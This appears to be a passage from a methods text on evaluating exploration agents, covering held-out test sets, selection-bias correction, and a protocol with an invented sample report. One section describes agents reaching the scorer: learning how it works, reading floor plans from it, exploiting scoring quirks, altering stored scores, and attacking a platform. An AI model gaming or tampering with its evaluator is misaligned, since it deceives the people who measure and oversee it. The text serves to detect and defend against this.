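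Researchers need one set of environments for training, another for tuning and selection, and a held-out set for the final test. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) keeps 16 cases per environment for choosing a checkpoint and 32 for the final result. Both sets stay on a server, and the agent never learns which cases they contain or how it performed on them. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) applies one selection rule to every method on validation tasks and uses the benchmark scores only for reporting.

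A choice made on separate data can still be poor. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) left unclear whether choosing a checkpoint on limited validation data was better than keeping the last one. The final test should therefore compare the chosen checkpoint with the last one, with both fixed beforehand.

Each look at the hidden score weakens the separation between agent and scorer, and detailed feedback weakens it faster. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) can allow an agent either one submission without feedback, or two with diagnostic feedback after a failed first attempt. That feedback comes from the hidden marking criteria, so the second attempt also measures how well the agent uses hints. A room-by-room breakdown of the score gives researchers similar hints, which they can use to tune the agent.

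Keeping the environments secret doesn't remove the selection bias. If 50 equally good methods each take a sealed test once, with independent errors of 1.5 points, the top scorer will look about 3.4 points better than it is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this bias for public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 ranked entries, the leading score of 79.2% is an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

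Their correction works by repeatedly drawing a smaller random sample of *m* tasks from the *N* available and picking the winner in each sample. The estimated bias is

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \text{average}\big(\text{winner's score in the sample} - \text{its score on all } N \text{ tasks}\big)$$

The square root accounts for the larger noise in the smaller samples. When Xu and colleagues chose winners on half of the tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 to 0.73 points. An evaluator who can't obtain new buildings could correct a coverage ranking in the same way if the tested buildings are a fair sample, but the method can't correct for years of fitting agents to those buildings.

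### Agents that can reach the scorer

An agent with access to files, software tools or a network may be able to act outside its intended test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

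Such behaviour can count as exploration, since the agent acts to gain information about its surroundings. But the building's coverage score is supposed to measure what the agent discovered by moving through it. If the agent obtains the floor plan from the scorer and goes straight to the 6 and the 10, it gets the maximum return and an exploration gap of 0. Its log looks exactly like the log of an agent that found the prizes legitimately, but the prize-swapping test could expose this behaviour.

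That test can miss an agent that learns only how the scorer works. Suppose the agent discovers that the scorer counts rooms but ignores doors. Like the agents trained on coverage, it can then take the shortest route through all eight rooms and stop. Swapping the prizes doesn't change what it does, because its actions don't depend on where they are. But its score no longer indicates how thoroughly it would explore if it didn't know how the scorer worked. If an agent alters the stored score, that score doesn't measure its exploration at all.

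An evaluator can measure how agents explore computer systems by building an isolated simulation with its own list of facts to discover. The scorer for that test must also be out of the agent's reach.

Discarding only the affected runs can introduce another bias. If the agent reached the scorer in 10 of 100 runs, those may be the runs where it searched most persistently, so an estimate of its normal exploration from the other 90 may be too low. The evaluator should report the problem, block the agent's access to the scorer and repeat all 100 runs.

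A shortcut to a high score is a problem even if current agents don't use it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found such shortcuts in 24 tasks of the AutoLab benchmark, even though several agents solved such tasks honestly. Nineteen of the 24 weaknesses involved hidden state or the evaluation pipeline. A later agent could exploit them, so the paper recommends a new audit whenever the task software, the scorer or the scoring rule changes. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* adds that a written instruction not to read the evaluator is no safeguard, because nothing forces the agent to obey it.

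Physically separating the scorer from the agent is more reliable. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a hidden scorer recalculates the results only after the agent has submitted its work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) has a separate agent score the work with a standard evaluator instead of code that the tested agent wrote. Another agent, checked against human judgement, looks through each run for attempts to game the evaluation.

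### A protocol and a completed report

The following protocol combines these precautions in the order in which an evaluator would apply them.

1. Fix the measure in advance. Before the first run, write down the list of places, the formula, the step limit, the number of runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. State which failures justify repeating a run.
2. Run the evaluator as a separate process over logs. The environment records the true states and sends them one way to the evaluator, which the agent and the training code can't reach. Keep the logs so that others can repeat the scoring.
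3. Keep one set of environments sealed. Someone outside the research team should generate it and release only the final result, after the team has frozen the agent.
4. Record every use of the score, including trial runs and versions that the team abandoned. Note who saw the score, on which environments and for what decision. A look that led to no change also counts.
5. Report what each party knew. Besides the acting agent, the training procedure and the evaluator, this includes the researchers.

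Suppose a team trains an agent with a bonus for new pictures, and the eight-room building is one of 100 sealed buildings. The completed report for that building might look like this, though all entries here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This trained agent can explore unfamiliar buildings of 6 to 12 rooms |
| Main measure, fixed before training | Share of accessible rooms entered in one 12-step episode |
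| Acting agent knew | The picture of its current room, including any prize, and its own history in the episode |
| Training procedure knew | The agent's pictures, actions and rewards in 200 other buildings; no room numbers or floor plans |
| Researchers knew | Floor plans and scores for 25 development buildings; nothing about the sealed buildings |
| Evaluator knew | Floor plans, room numbers and prizes for all buildings |
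| Selection | Best of 20 checkpoints by average coverage of the development buildings |
| Uses of the score | Development set: 20 to choose a checkpoint, 2 to correct a logging fault. Sealed set: 1 |
| Log for the eight-room building | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 3, 2, 1, 5, 1 |
| Coverage of this building | 7 of 8 rooms, or 88% |
| Return in this building | 12 out of a possible 16; exploration gap 0, exploitation gap 4 |
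| Average coverage of the sealed set | 80% (95% interval 77% to 83%); random movement 48% |
| Average coverage of the development set | 84% for the chosen checkpoint |
| Access checks | The agent's system had no route to the evaluator; the team excluded and repeated no runs |
| Limit of the claim | One training run, so the result doesn't show how well the training method usually works |

The exploitation gap arose because the agent took the 10 and the 2 before it saw the 6. The agent missed only room 6, and counting its pictures would not have revealed that.

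The team should report 80% as its main result, because it used the 84% to choose the checkpoint. The four-point difference may come from that choice, or the sealed buildings may have been a little harder. The building can no longer serve as a sealed test once the team publishes this log and the floor plan. The team can move it to the development set but needs a new building for the next final evaluation.
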